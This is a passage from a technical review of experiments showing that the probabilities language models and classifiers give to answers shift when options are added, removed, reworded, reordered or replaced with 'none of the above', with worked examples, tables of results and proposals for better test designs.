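| Label from an unrelated field | "sports news" | 0.20–0.23 nats |
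| Random label from the same set | "exchange rate" | 0.20–0.21 nats |
| Label similar to A | "card not working" | 0.26–0.31 nats |
| Label similar to B | "delivery time for a transfer" | 0.24–0.32 nats |
| Paraphrase of B | "how long a new card takes to come" | 0.43–0.52 nats |

The ranges cover the two collections of messages. The news items gave similar results.

Getting these figures required some care, because two identical calls to Jev typically differ by about 0.1 nats. Even an option with no effect would therefore seem to move the odds. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice and computed, for each text,

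squared excess = (shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

where n₃ is the difference between the two runs with three options and n₂ the difference between the two runs with two. Each of these differences contains the noise of two runs, and halving the sum leaves the noise expected in a single comparison. For example, a shift of 0.30 nats with repeat differences of 0.20 and 0.10 has a squared excess of 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065. They averaged the squared excess over texts and took the square root, which gives the systematic shift. Because the shifts are squared first, movements in opposite directions do not cancel.

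Each comparison also controls for order by averaging the results from a list with A before B and a list with B before A, so a general preference for earlier options cancels out.

### How far one option moved the odds

Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the two original answers by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats for the same comparisons. Even the unrelated label did this, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability on average. Rescaling the original answers' probabilities to make room for the label can't explain the shift, because rescaling leaves their ratio unchanged. Under probability theory, the ratio could change if the new option overlapped with one of the answers or if its presence were evidence for one over the other, but neither is true of "Sports news" in a question about a bank card. If Jev's probabilities are conditional credences, these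 shifts are inconsistencies.

Suppose that A has probability 0.70 and B has 0.30, so the odds are 2.33 to 1. A shift of 0.3 nats multiplies or divides the odds by e^0.3 = 1.35, which makes them 3.15 or 1.73 to 1 and A's probability 0.76 or 0.63. A researcher who attributes belief when the probability is above 0.7 could therefore conclude either that Jev believes A or that it doesn't, depending on whether the list included an option that Jev almost never picks.

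The shifts mostly went in different directions on different texts, so averaging over many questions would hide most of the effect. With the unrelated label last in the list, the average movement was 0.05 nats towards the right answer, compared with a systematic shift of at least 0.20 nats. The direction was clearer for labels similar to B, which took probability from B and moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats on average. Labels similar to A had no detectable average effect.

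The added option usually did not change the top choice. On the banking messages, Jev's top choice changed in 5 to 6% of cases for every kind of option except the paraphrase, compared with 1% between identical calls. On the messages where A and B each had a non-negligible share, the rate was 14 to 16%.

### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The paraphrase needs a different standard because it states the same proposition as B. Jev's average probabilities fell between the predictions of Luce's formula and those of elimination by aspects.

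| Option | Before | After | Luce's formula | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.49 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.344 | 0.236 | 0.26 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase of B | | 0.124 | 0.26 | 0.172 |

Option A kept nearly all its probability. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, less than an even split would give it, but it scored higher than the original on a quarter of the texts.

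In the largest shift in the experiment, the odds of A against B's original wording rose by 0.37 nats on average, while the odds of A against both wordings together fell by 0.11 nats. Coherence constrains only the second comparison, so much of the rise was a harmless division of B's probability between two descriptions. A researcher who tracked only the original wording would mistake a small loss of confidence in A for a gain.

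### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues then lengthened the list in steps to 255 options. In the main version of this test, A and B came first in the list. When the added options were unrelated labels, the systematic shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they were labels from the same set, plus unrelated ones once those ran out, the shift reached 0.80. A shift of 1 nat turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.86 or 0.46, depending on its direction. In long lists, the unrelated labels also lowered the log odds of the right answer on average, by 0.31 nats at 255 options.

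By contrast, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.001. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes each list of options as a whole, so that an option's score depends on the others in the list, though they did not examine the model's internals.

### How a language model compares

Jev is a closed model that does not generate text, and in these tasks it classifies messages rather than judging claims about the world. Results from Jev alone are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's beliefs. Rajput and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison with Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open language model. They listed the options in its prompt and measured the probability of each option's name as the continuation. They also tested Kev-4B, a decision model that scores each option independently and then rescales the scores.

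| System | Systematic shift from one added option | A against B alone, after the paraphrase | A against both wordings of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 nats | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 nats | +0.01 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 nats | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Adding one option typically doubled or halved the Qwen model's odds, and at the top of the range it tripled them or cut them to a third. This is the best measurement here of how the option set affects a language model, but it comes from one small model that was not trained as an assistant, and it uses only one way of reading the answer. The model also chose the right label for only 55% of these difficult pairs, and its odds may move more easily on such pairs than on facts it has learned well. Rajput and colleagues classed the comparison as exploratory.

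Kev-4B satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) almost perfectly but still mishandles a paraphrase. Because it scores each wording separately, adding a second wording of B takes probability from A as well as from the first wording of B. The model's log-odds for A against the two wordings combined fell by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 that Luce's formula predicts.

### Asking about each option separately

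Another way to stop options from affecting one another is to ask about each in a separate question. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". No added option changed the ratio for A and B by more than 0.02 nats, even with 128 labels. This is largely expected from the earlier result on separate questions, because adding a label adds a question and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

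This stability came with lower accuracy. Choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than a choice question with the same labels, and about 16 points less often with 128 labels. A plausible explanation is that seeing similar labels side by side helps Jev tell them apart. If so, the other labels make a label's probability more informative as well as changing it, and a researcher cannot remove their influence without losing some of that information.

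### Predicting a long list from pairs

A researcher might try to measure how strongly a model favours one answer by pairing that answer with each rival in turn and combining the results. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) tested this method in November 2026 on Laya, a small open model. Laya is an encoder, which reads the whole question and text together and does not generate text. Like Jev, it returns a probability for each option. Khan and colleagues used both the released version and one they had trained further on support tickets and staff requests that a language model had written and labelled.

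The calculation starts with a two-option question for each rival. Suppose the right answer, A, has odds of r₁ to 1 against the first rival, r₂ to 1 against the second, and so on. Under IIA the same odds hold in the full list, so the first rival's probability there must be P(A) / r₁ and the second's P(A) / r₂. All the probabilities sum to one, which means that

P(A) × (1 + Σ 1/r_j) = 1

P(A) = 1 / (1 + Σ 1/r_j), summing over every rival j

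For the invented model, Canberra's odds might be 3 to 1 over Sydney, 4 to 1 over Melbourne and 12 to 1 over Perth. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.083) = 0.60, the same share Canberra got in the list of four.

Laya did not behave this way. In lists of 12 and 24 options, the composed probability of the right answer differed from the measured one by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. The method predicted accuracy better. When Khan and colleagues counted a composed answer as correct if A had beaten every rival one on one, the accuracy was within 4.7 points of the accuracy with the full list. But A had also beaten every rival in 22 to 38% of the cases that the model got wrong with the full list, so no single rival explains those errors.

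#### The effect of temperature

Some of the miss of 9 to 23 points may come from temperature rather than the added options. The released version of Laya divides its logits by a temperature of 1.91 when there are two options and 0.5 when there are more than ten. A raw gap of 2 nats between two options therefore becomes odds of 2.8 to 1 in a pair but 55 to 1 in a long list. Counting only those two options, the leading answer's probability is 0.74 in the pair and 0.98 in the long list. Khan and colleagues compose their probabilities from raw gaps. Unless the composed and measured figures use the same temperature, comparing them mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of the added options.

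A different analysis avoids the problem by removing the temperature scaling and measuring how the raw logit gap between A and one fixed rival changes as options are added. The gap widened by 0.24 to 2.07 nats with each doubling of the number of options, and no confidence interval included zero. The largest increases came from the retrained version, which divides every logit by 5, so 2.07 nats on the raw scale is about 0.41 nats in the probabilities that a user sees. IIA fails for Laya on either scale.

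Longer lists raised the right answer's odds against a fixed rival in Laya, whereas unrelated padding lowered them in Jev. The experiments used different rivals, padding and models, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But because the odds moved in opposite directions, no simple correction, such as adding a fixed number of nats for each doubling of the list, would work for every model and every kind of option.

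#### What this means for pairwise questions

Pairwise questions can often identify the answer a model would choose from a longer list, but they are a poor way to find the probability it would give that answer. For example, if a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.75 against Sydney and 0.80 against Melbourne, those two numbers do not determine the probability it would give Canberra with all three cities as options.

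The method is also harder to use when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Khan and colleagues could build each calculation around the correct label, but a researcher investigating an unknown belief has to choose which answer to compare the others with. If the pairwise odds are inconsistent, that choice changes the result. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 for Canberra against Sydney, 4 to 1 for Canberra against Melbourne and 2 to 1 for Sydney against Melbourne. The two comparisons with Canberra give it a probability of 0.63, but the two with Sydney give Canberra 0.67. Asking about every pair, not just those that include one chosen answer, would expose such a conflict.

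### Rules for adding, removing and splitting options

These experiments each focus on one or two systems, but *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) compares 21 openly released decision models that accept the same kind of request as Jev. They do not include the hosted Jev model or any general-purpose language model. The benchmark keeps the text the same, changes the question, and checks whether the new probabilities are consistent with the old ones.

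Feng measures each misfit by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A test passes if the distance is at most 0.05. Removing Perth from the invented model's list, for example, should change the remaining shares from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.63, 0.21 and 0.16. If the model instead answers 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17, the distance from the exact values is 0.052, and the test narrowly fails.

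| Change to the options | Requirement | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated option | Original options keep their relative shares | 86.9% |
| Remove one option | Remaining options keep their relative shares | 72.4% |
| Ask about two options alone | The pair keeps its relative shares | 67.3% |
| Merge two options | The new option gets the sum of their shares | 59.3% |
| Split one option by a condition | The parts add up to the original share | 58.1% |
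| Add an exact copy of an option | The copies add up to the original share | 66.7% |
| Add a reworded copy | The two wordings add up to the original share | 67.3% |

IIA covers the first three rules. The others apply when the new list describes the same possibilities in more or less detail. If a list replaces "a coastal city" with "Sydney" and "another coastal city", the probabilities of the two new options should add up to that of the old one. In people, the unpacking effect would make the total higher than that. The pass rates show that models often break this rule too, but not whether their totals are also too high.

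A large change in odds can also pass the benchmark. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 shifts the log-odds by 0.20 nats, about as much as the unrelated option did in Jev. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 shifts them by 0.75 nats, yet passes just as easily. The benchmark therefore allows larger shifts in log-odds when a model strongly favours an answer than when the options are close.

Results varied widely between models. Three of the 21 passed every test of the IIA rules, while the lowest-scoring model passed a third of them. Kev-4B, the independent scorer whose odds hardly moved in Rajput and colleagues' experiment, passed 87.5%, so its stability may not extend to every kind of question. According to Feng, Kev-4B's developer built it from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the same language model whose odds moved most when Rajput and colleagues read them from a prompt. Dependence on the option set is evidently affected by further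 training and by how the options enter the calculation, as well as by the underlying network.

High scores on these rules do not establish that a model has sensible credences. Feng included a reference program that ignores the text and divides probability equally among the options. It passes every IIA test but fails when one option is split in two. With four options, each gets 0.25. After the split there are five options at 0.20 each, so the two parts total 0.40 instead of the required 0.25.

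JevBench also tests the conditional reading of a choice question. When a yes/no question asked about one option, the probability of "yes" matched that option's share in the choice question in only 8% of tests. The two can differ without being inconsistent if the yes/no answer allows for possibilities outside the list. The probabilities of "yes" for all the options should then add up to no more than one, and dividing each by their total should give the shares from the choice question. Feng found that 92% of the mismatches broke one of these conditions by more than the tolerance, so most of the disagreements between the two formats were real inconsistencies, at least in these models.

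### Removing an answer from a survey question

One report, Johnson's doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026), does concern language models that generate text. It describes work from 2022 with two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. Johnson adapted questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, and compared the models' probabilities for the answers with the answers people gave.

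One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. Johnson describes removing the answer "not at all important", which had received very little probability. In her example, "very important" then falls from 84% to 75% and "not very important" rises from 7% to 15%, so the odds between them drop from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of 0.88 nats. Under IIA, the share of "very important" should have risen slightly, because removing an option frees its probability for those that remain.

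These figures seem to be illustrative. Johnson writes that the model "might" assign them, and only the 84% appears elsewhere in her account as a measured result, for a version of PaLM. The 0.88 nats is therefore not comparable to the measured shifts for Jev or Qwen. Johnson's claim that the models repeatedly violated IIA, however, is based on what she observed in her testing.

Johnson submitted each question and answer to the model as a separate pair, then rescaled the scores to add up to 100%. If the prompt contained only the question and the answer being tested, removing another answer could not change the ratio between any two scores for the same wording of the question. The violation she describes is possible if the prompt also listed the available answers, because removing one would change the model's input. Google has since retired or replaced these model versions, so nobody can repeat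 the test exactly.

### Order and labels

Adding an option often also changes the order and labels of the existing options. Suppose a question offers "A. Canberra" and "B. Sydney", and a researcher inserts Melbourne at the top. Canberra moves to second place and its letter changes from A to B. A model that tends to choose the letter A would now give Canberra a lower probability, whichever city was added. To isolate the effect of the new option, the researcher has to control for both order and labels.

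Rajput and colleagues averaged over the two orders of A and B to remove any general preference for the first place, which was small for the customer messages. They also replaced the options' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description, but this did not reduce the shifts. The added option's position still affected the size of the shift. An option similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.18 nats when it came first and by 0.10 nats when it came last.

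The evidence for a position effect is weaker in Laya. Khan and colleagues randomized the position of the right answer and tested whether accuracy differed between positions. Their planned test found a difference in only one of six comparisons. A test they added after seeing the data found that accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points from the first position to the last in four of the six.

Changing the order disrupted the models in JevBench more than adding an unrelated option did. When the options, or the levels of a rating scale, appeared in a different order, 61.7% of tests passed. When the options had new identifiers, 68.5% passed. Feng also swapped the descriptions of two options but not their identifiers, and the probabilities moved with the descriptions in half of the tests. A score that seems to be about a proposition may therefore depend partly on the identifier attached to it.

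Other current work supports the concern about order. According to Khan and colleagues' review, Zhang and colleagues found that readouts from a pretrained language model were biased towards some positions and labels in lists of 20 options. Averaging over rotations of the list, so that each option appeared in every position, cut the rate of changed answers from 33% to 14% on one task and 18% on another. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity to order grew with the number of options, and that such averaging reduced but did not eliminate it.

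Averaging over the order of the options is worthwhile for estimating a probability from one fixed list, but it does not make probabilities from different lists comparable. Rajput and colleagues measured shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats in Jev even after averaging over matched orders.

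## Experiments that supply a list or leave the right answer off it

Supplying a list of answers where there was none changes a question more than adding a third option to an existing list. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may recognise "Canberra" in a list, or may reach it by ruling out the other cities. A list also normally implies that one of its options is right, which gives even a person with no idea a reason to pick something. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

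### The same questions with and without options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine language models the same factual questions in two ways. One prompt asked for a free-text answer, and the other listed the right answer and three distractors in random order. Both also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, so the study measured verbalized confidence. The models ranged from the small Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, and none is recent. GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models tested, also wrote the distractors and graded all the answers.

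Chhikara measured calibration by *expected calibration error*, which groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. The table shows some of the results on SimpleQA (deliberately hard questions), FaVIQ (medium difficulty), and TriviaQA (easier).

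| Model and questions | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, four options | Calibration error, free text | Calibration error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA | 5% | 44% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56% | 81% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 96% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
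| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

Guessing explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o-mini had kept its right answers on SimpleQA and picked at random on the other questions, it would have scored 31%, not the 47% it reached. Recognition and elimination presumably account for the rest, though the experiment can't separate them. Some of the distractors may also have been easy to reject, since a language model made them up.

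The list sometimes led a model to answer wrongly where it had been right without one. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o picked a distractor for 137 questions that it had answered correctly in free text, about 9% of its correct answers. The list also nearly eliminated non-answers. Gemma-2-9B failed to attempt 33% of the questions in free text but only 2% when given options.

#### Why calibration improved

Calibration error fell in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their answer. But the models' confidence seems to have hardly changed. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if a model is overconfident in every confidence band, which is likely when the error is as large as 0.75. By this estimate, GPT-4o-mini's average confidence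 on SimpleQA was 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. Its calibration improved mainly because its accuracy rose by 39 percentage points.

The two exceptions are GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. With options, GPT-4o got 4.5% of the answers wrong, so overconfidence could add at most 0.045 to its calibration error, even if it had stated 100% confidence every time. The remaining 0.038 or more must come from answers on which its confidence was too low. The prompt may have caused this, since its examples give a confidence of 91 for Paris as the capital of France and 87 for Oregon as the state between Washington and California. A model that imitated them would state a confidence of about 90% on questions that it gets right 96% of the time.

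### Confidence over up to 60 candidates

In Chhikara's experiment the model saw the list. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested 29 small and medium-sized open models without showing them one. For each fact they wrote one statement per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They then computed each statement's log-probability, ℓ, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and normalised over the K candidates:

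confidence = exp(ℓ_top) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), summing over all K candidates

where ℓ_top is the score of the most probable statement. Because the model processes each statement separately, the other candidates cannot remind it of anything or affect its scores. The ratio between any two candidates stays fixed, so this method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by construction. A longer list can only add terms to the sum or introduce a new top answer.

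Kissling and colleagues varied the length of the list by drawing subsets of the 60 candidates for each question. As they added candidates, average confidence and accuracy both fell. In next-token predictors with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy. These models were overconfident, so their calibration improved. In Qwen3.5-4B and in BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, accuracy fell faster at first and calibration got worse.

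Kissling and colleagues do not explain the different rates, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose the statements about Canberra and Sydney have probabilities in the ratio 6 to 2, which gives Canberra a confidence of 0.75. Adding Melbourne with a weight of 1.5 and Perth with 0.5 lowers this to 0.60, although Canberra is still the top answer. Every added candidate lowers the leader's confidence, but accuracy falls only when a new candidate overtakes the right answer, so confidence falls faster if most new candidates are weak. But if Ballarat then joined the list with a weight of 30, it would become the top answer with a confidence of 30/40 = 0.75, and the model would be wrong and more confident than it was at 0.60. Accuracy can fall faster in models whose scores are far apart, because one candidate takes nearly all the probability whether or not it is right.

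Calibration error levelled off at 15 to 20 candidates for the larger models and for models like BERT, probably because a list of this length usually includes a strong wrong answer. If the wrong answers are drawn at random from 59, a list of five has a 31% chance of including at least one of the five strongest, and a list of 20 has an 87% chance. Adding more candidates after that makes less difference.

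The length of the list can determine whether a model counts as badly overconfident. Kissling and colleagues found much larger calibration errors on a second set of questions, which had only four options each, than on their main set. To find out why, they cut the lists in the main set to five options. GPT-2 Large then had an accuracy of 49% and a calibration error of 0.33, almost the same as OPT-6.7B's 49% and 0.32 on the second set.

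Despite these results, showing a model a longer list may not make its confidence more accurate. *Self-Ensemble* (2025) reports that language models answering multiple-choice questions with many options are underconfident in their right answers and overconfident in their wrong ones. Its remedy is to split the options into smaller groups and combine the results.

### When "none of the above" is the right answer

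Every list discussed so far has included the right answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of lists without it. According to *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Kadavath and colleagues replaced an option with "none of the above" in questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and found that accuracy and calibration worsened for models of every size.

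Tam and colleagues object that the substitution doesn't suit every question. In one MMLU question, the right term for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind is "a fetus", but if a researcher removes that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They therefore used GPT-4o to select questions with a single exact answer. Its selections agreed with human judgement on only 72% of a sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remain.

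They then gave 28 models three versions of each question. One had the usual four options, another replaced the right answer with "none of the above", and the third replaced a wrong answer with it. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Usual options | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 49% | 83% |
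| Claude 3 Haiku | 80% | 21% | 76% |
| Average of 28 models | 74% | 35% | 67% |

Average accuracy fell by more than half when "none of the above" was the right answer. Six of the models scored below the 25% expected from random choice, which suggests that they tended to avoid the option as well as having difficulty rejecting the others. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, average accuracy fell by 6 points. If the models had simply ignored the option, this change would have made the questions easier.

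People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then find that it isn't among the options. In subjects such as business ethics, the model has to compare the options, and one usually looks best. Accuracy also depended on how the right option was worded. GPT-4o-mini chose it 48% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 38% when it was worded "Answer not found". For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 32% and 13%.

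Tam and colleagues also measured GPT-4o-mini's confidence, using the token probability of the option it chose. For this test, they told the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. Its confidence was only about 0.03 lower on average when "none of the above" replaced the right answer.

#### Training a model to use the option

Further training changed this behaviour without supplying new facts. Tam and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer all three versions of the training questions, then trained it to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was right, and hardly changed on ordinary questions. Missing knowledge therefore cannot fully explain the low score before training.

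The trained model also chose "none of the above" more often when that option was wrong, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 64% to 55%. Training had partly just made it more likely to pick the option, which is no better a guide to its beliefs than its earlier tendency to avoid it. But its accuracy rose by more than this on questions where "none of the above" was right, so it also got better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

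### Removing the right answer from questions about videos

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and tested models that take in video frames as well as text. In one prompt, they listed "None of the above" as the last option. In another, they left it off the list but told the model to give that reply if no option was correct. In the third, they asked for the letter of one of the given options and didn't hint that all of them might be wrong. The table shows how often each model indicated that the answer was missing.

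| Model and test | Accuracy with the right answer listed | "None of the above" listed | Permission to reply "None of the above" | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, EgoSchema | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o, EgoSchema | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Video-MME | 69% | 34% | 44% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, Video-MME | 64% | 41% | 9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Video-MME | 67% | 17% | 16% | 0.7% |

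The models' confidence again changed little. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that six models gave their chosen options with and without the right answer on the list, and found that the two distributions largely overlapped. In two Gemma models, most of these probabilities were close to 1 in both cases. "None of the above" usually had a probability near zero.

These probabilities are hard to reconcile with coherent credences. Suppose a model gives Canberra 0.60 in the list of four cities, and a researcher replaces "Canberra" with "none of the above". The new option is true whenever the capital is Canberra, so it should get at least 0.60 unless the change of list is itself evidence. Support theory predicts that people would give it less, because the phrase does not name the cities it covers. The near-zero values in the video test are also lower than coherent credences would be.

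A model that knows the right answer should find it easier to tell when that answer is missing. Across nine models, the odds of choosing "None of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. But most models usually picked a distractor even on those questions.

Giving the models more video frames made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to reject a list without the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helps a model match an option to the video but doesn't help it judge whether any option is right. Moving "None of the above" within the list did not remove the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on its position.

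#### Reasoning before answering

Wang and colleagues instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to check each option against the video before deciding. When the prompt also hinted that the answer might be missing, this instruction raised the rate at which the model chose "None of the above" from 17% to 48%. Without the hint, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 4.4%. Checking the options this way also lowered the model's accuracy on the original questions by 3 points.

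Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the highest rate on EgoSchema when "None of the above" was on the list. But reasoning isn't enough, since the models in Tam and colleagues' test also reasoned and lost more than half their accuracy. Neither experiment includes the leading models of late 2026, which may reject faulty lists much more often.

Similar evidence exists for text-only models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Góral and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, makes models less likely to detect that every option is wrong.

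### What a choice from an incomplete list shows

When a model picks X from a list that omits the true answer, the choice shows only that the model favored X over the other options listed, however high X scored. Maya, for example, gave Sydney 0.86 when the only other option was Melbourne, but thought Canberra more likely than Sydney. The same limit applies when a test for an implanted false belief leaves the true answer off its list.

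Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives it Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as answer choices. A model that is certain that the capital is Canberra might still answer "Sydney" every time, because Sydney is the largest of the three and people often mistake it for the capital. The researcher could rule this out by adding Canberra to the list.

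Adding "none of the above" is a weaker remedy. If the model chooses it, that is some evidence that the model doesn't believe Sydney is the capital, provided it doesn't choose "none of the above" just as often when the right answer is listed. If the model chooses Sydney, the researcher learns little, because many models choose a distractor even when they can identify the right answer. A probability of 0.02 for "none of the above" is likewise poor evidence that the model has a credence of 0.98 that one of the listed cities is the capital.

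### Do test questions imply that their answer is listed?

One defence of the models is that test questions nearly always include the correct answer, so a model that picks the best option has understood the task. Wang and colleagues asked for the letter of one of the given options, and "Sydney" was arguably the most helpful reply. The near-zero detection rates without a hint are therefore weak evidence that the models held a false belief. A model with the right credences could produce the same rates if it answered on the supposition that one option is correct.

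The defence is less convincing when "none of the above" is on the list, because one option must then be right. Someone could still reasonably expect that option to be a distractor. Tam and colleagues found that only 2.5% of MMLU questions include "none of the above". But this expectation should matter less to someone who is confident of the answer.

Imagine two people who see the options Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the above". Both think that when test writers include this last option, they make it the right answer 10% of the time, and that the choice of cities carries no other evidence. The first person has a credence of 0.99 in Canberra and 0.01 in the three listed cities together. Weighting each credence by how likely the writer was to produce such a list gives

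P("none of the above") = (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92

The second person has a credence of 0.60 in Canberra and 0.40 in the listed cities, and the same calculation gives 0.14. So an expectation about test writers can justify choosing a listed city when a model is unsure, but hardly when it is nearly certain of Canberra.

The different prompts in the video experiment provide a partial test. Listing "None of the above" or permitting that reply raised most models' detection rates well above zero, so some of the failure without a hint does come from how the models treat the task. However, most models' rates stayed low even when the prompt allowed for every option being wrong. The rates also depended on how the prompt did this. MiMo-VL-7B's rate was 41% when "None of the above" was on the list and 9% when the prompt only permitted that reply.

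In a better test, a researcher would truthfully tell the model how often the lists omit the right answer, for example 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. If expectations about tests explain the failure, the model should choose "none of the above" more often as the stated percentage rises, with the largest increase on questions where it is unsure. On questions where it is nearly certain, it should reject lists that omit the answer even at 10%. The researcher would need to establish beforehand how certain the model is on each question, for example by asking for a free-text answer several times in separate conversations.

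Experiments could also vary the source of the list. A prompt might explain that a program drew the cities at random without knowing the answer, which removes any reason to trust the list. Or it could drop the test format and have a user ask whether to address a letter for the Australian parliament to Sydney or Melbourne. A model that corrects the user but picks Sydney when a test question offers the same two cities is probably following a convention about tests.

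Each of these prompts also needs a version that lists the right answer. Otherwise, a model that rejects every list would get a perfect score, and the researcher would mistake a tendency to reject lists for knowledge of the capital.

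## Experiments that ask about each answer separately

To avoid relying on a list of alternatives, a researcher can ask about each possible answer separately, with questions such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" When Rajput and colleagues did this with Jev, the ratio between two answers stayed steady however many labels they added. But the probabilities can still be inconsistent when their ratios are steady. The invented model's separate probabilities for Canberra and Sydney, for example, totalled 1.15, although at most one of the two cities can be the capital.

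Anyone can spot that mistake without knowing the capital of Australia, so tests of this kind need no answer key and can use questions that nobody can answer yet, such as forecasts. The researcher only has to know how the propositions are related. If exactly one of a set of answers must be true, their probabilities have to sum to one, and so do those of a statement and its negation. A statement also cannot be more probable than something it entails. Passing such a test is weak evidence of knowledge, though, because a model that splits its probability evenly over the answers also passes.

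### Ten questions about one item

Li and colleagues applied the design to 160 items in September 2026. In 100 of them, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it reads a medical research question with passages from a study and decides whether the passages support a yes, support a no or leave the matter uncertain.

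Li and colleagues asked three yes/no questions about each of the three labels. For "entailment", they asked whether the label is entailment, whether it is not entailment, and whether it is either neutral or contradiction. Besides these nine questions, they asked the model to choose among all three labels. They sent each of the ten questions in a separate request.

Since exactly one label applies to each item, coherent answers to "the label is X" must average 1/3 over the three labels, and answers to the other two forms must average 2/3. The table compares these values with the average probability of "yes" from Jev and from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that answered without reasoning first.

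| Question form | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels of an item totalled 1.14 on average, and the total exceeded one for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token probabilities totalled 0.71.

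Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for the separate answers will add up to more than one, as Jev's did and Qwen's did not. But neither system showed the unpacking effect, in which "Y or Z" is judged more probable than "not X". Jev's probability for "Y or Z" was 0.050 lower than for "not X", and Qwen's was 0.063 lower. Packed descriptions are therefore a poor explanation of Jev's excess. A pull towards 1/2 explains it better, since a pull strong enough to raise 0.333 to 0.380 would lower 0.667 to 0.620, close to the 0.624 that Jev gave to "Y or Z". However, it doesn't explain why the negated statements stayed near 0.667.

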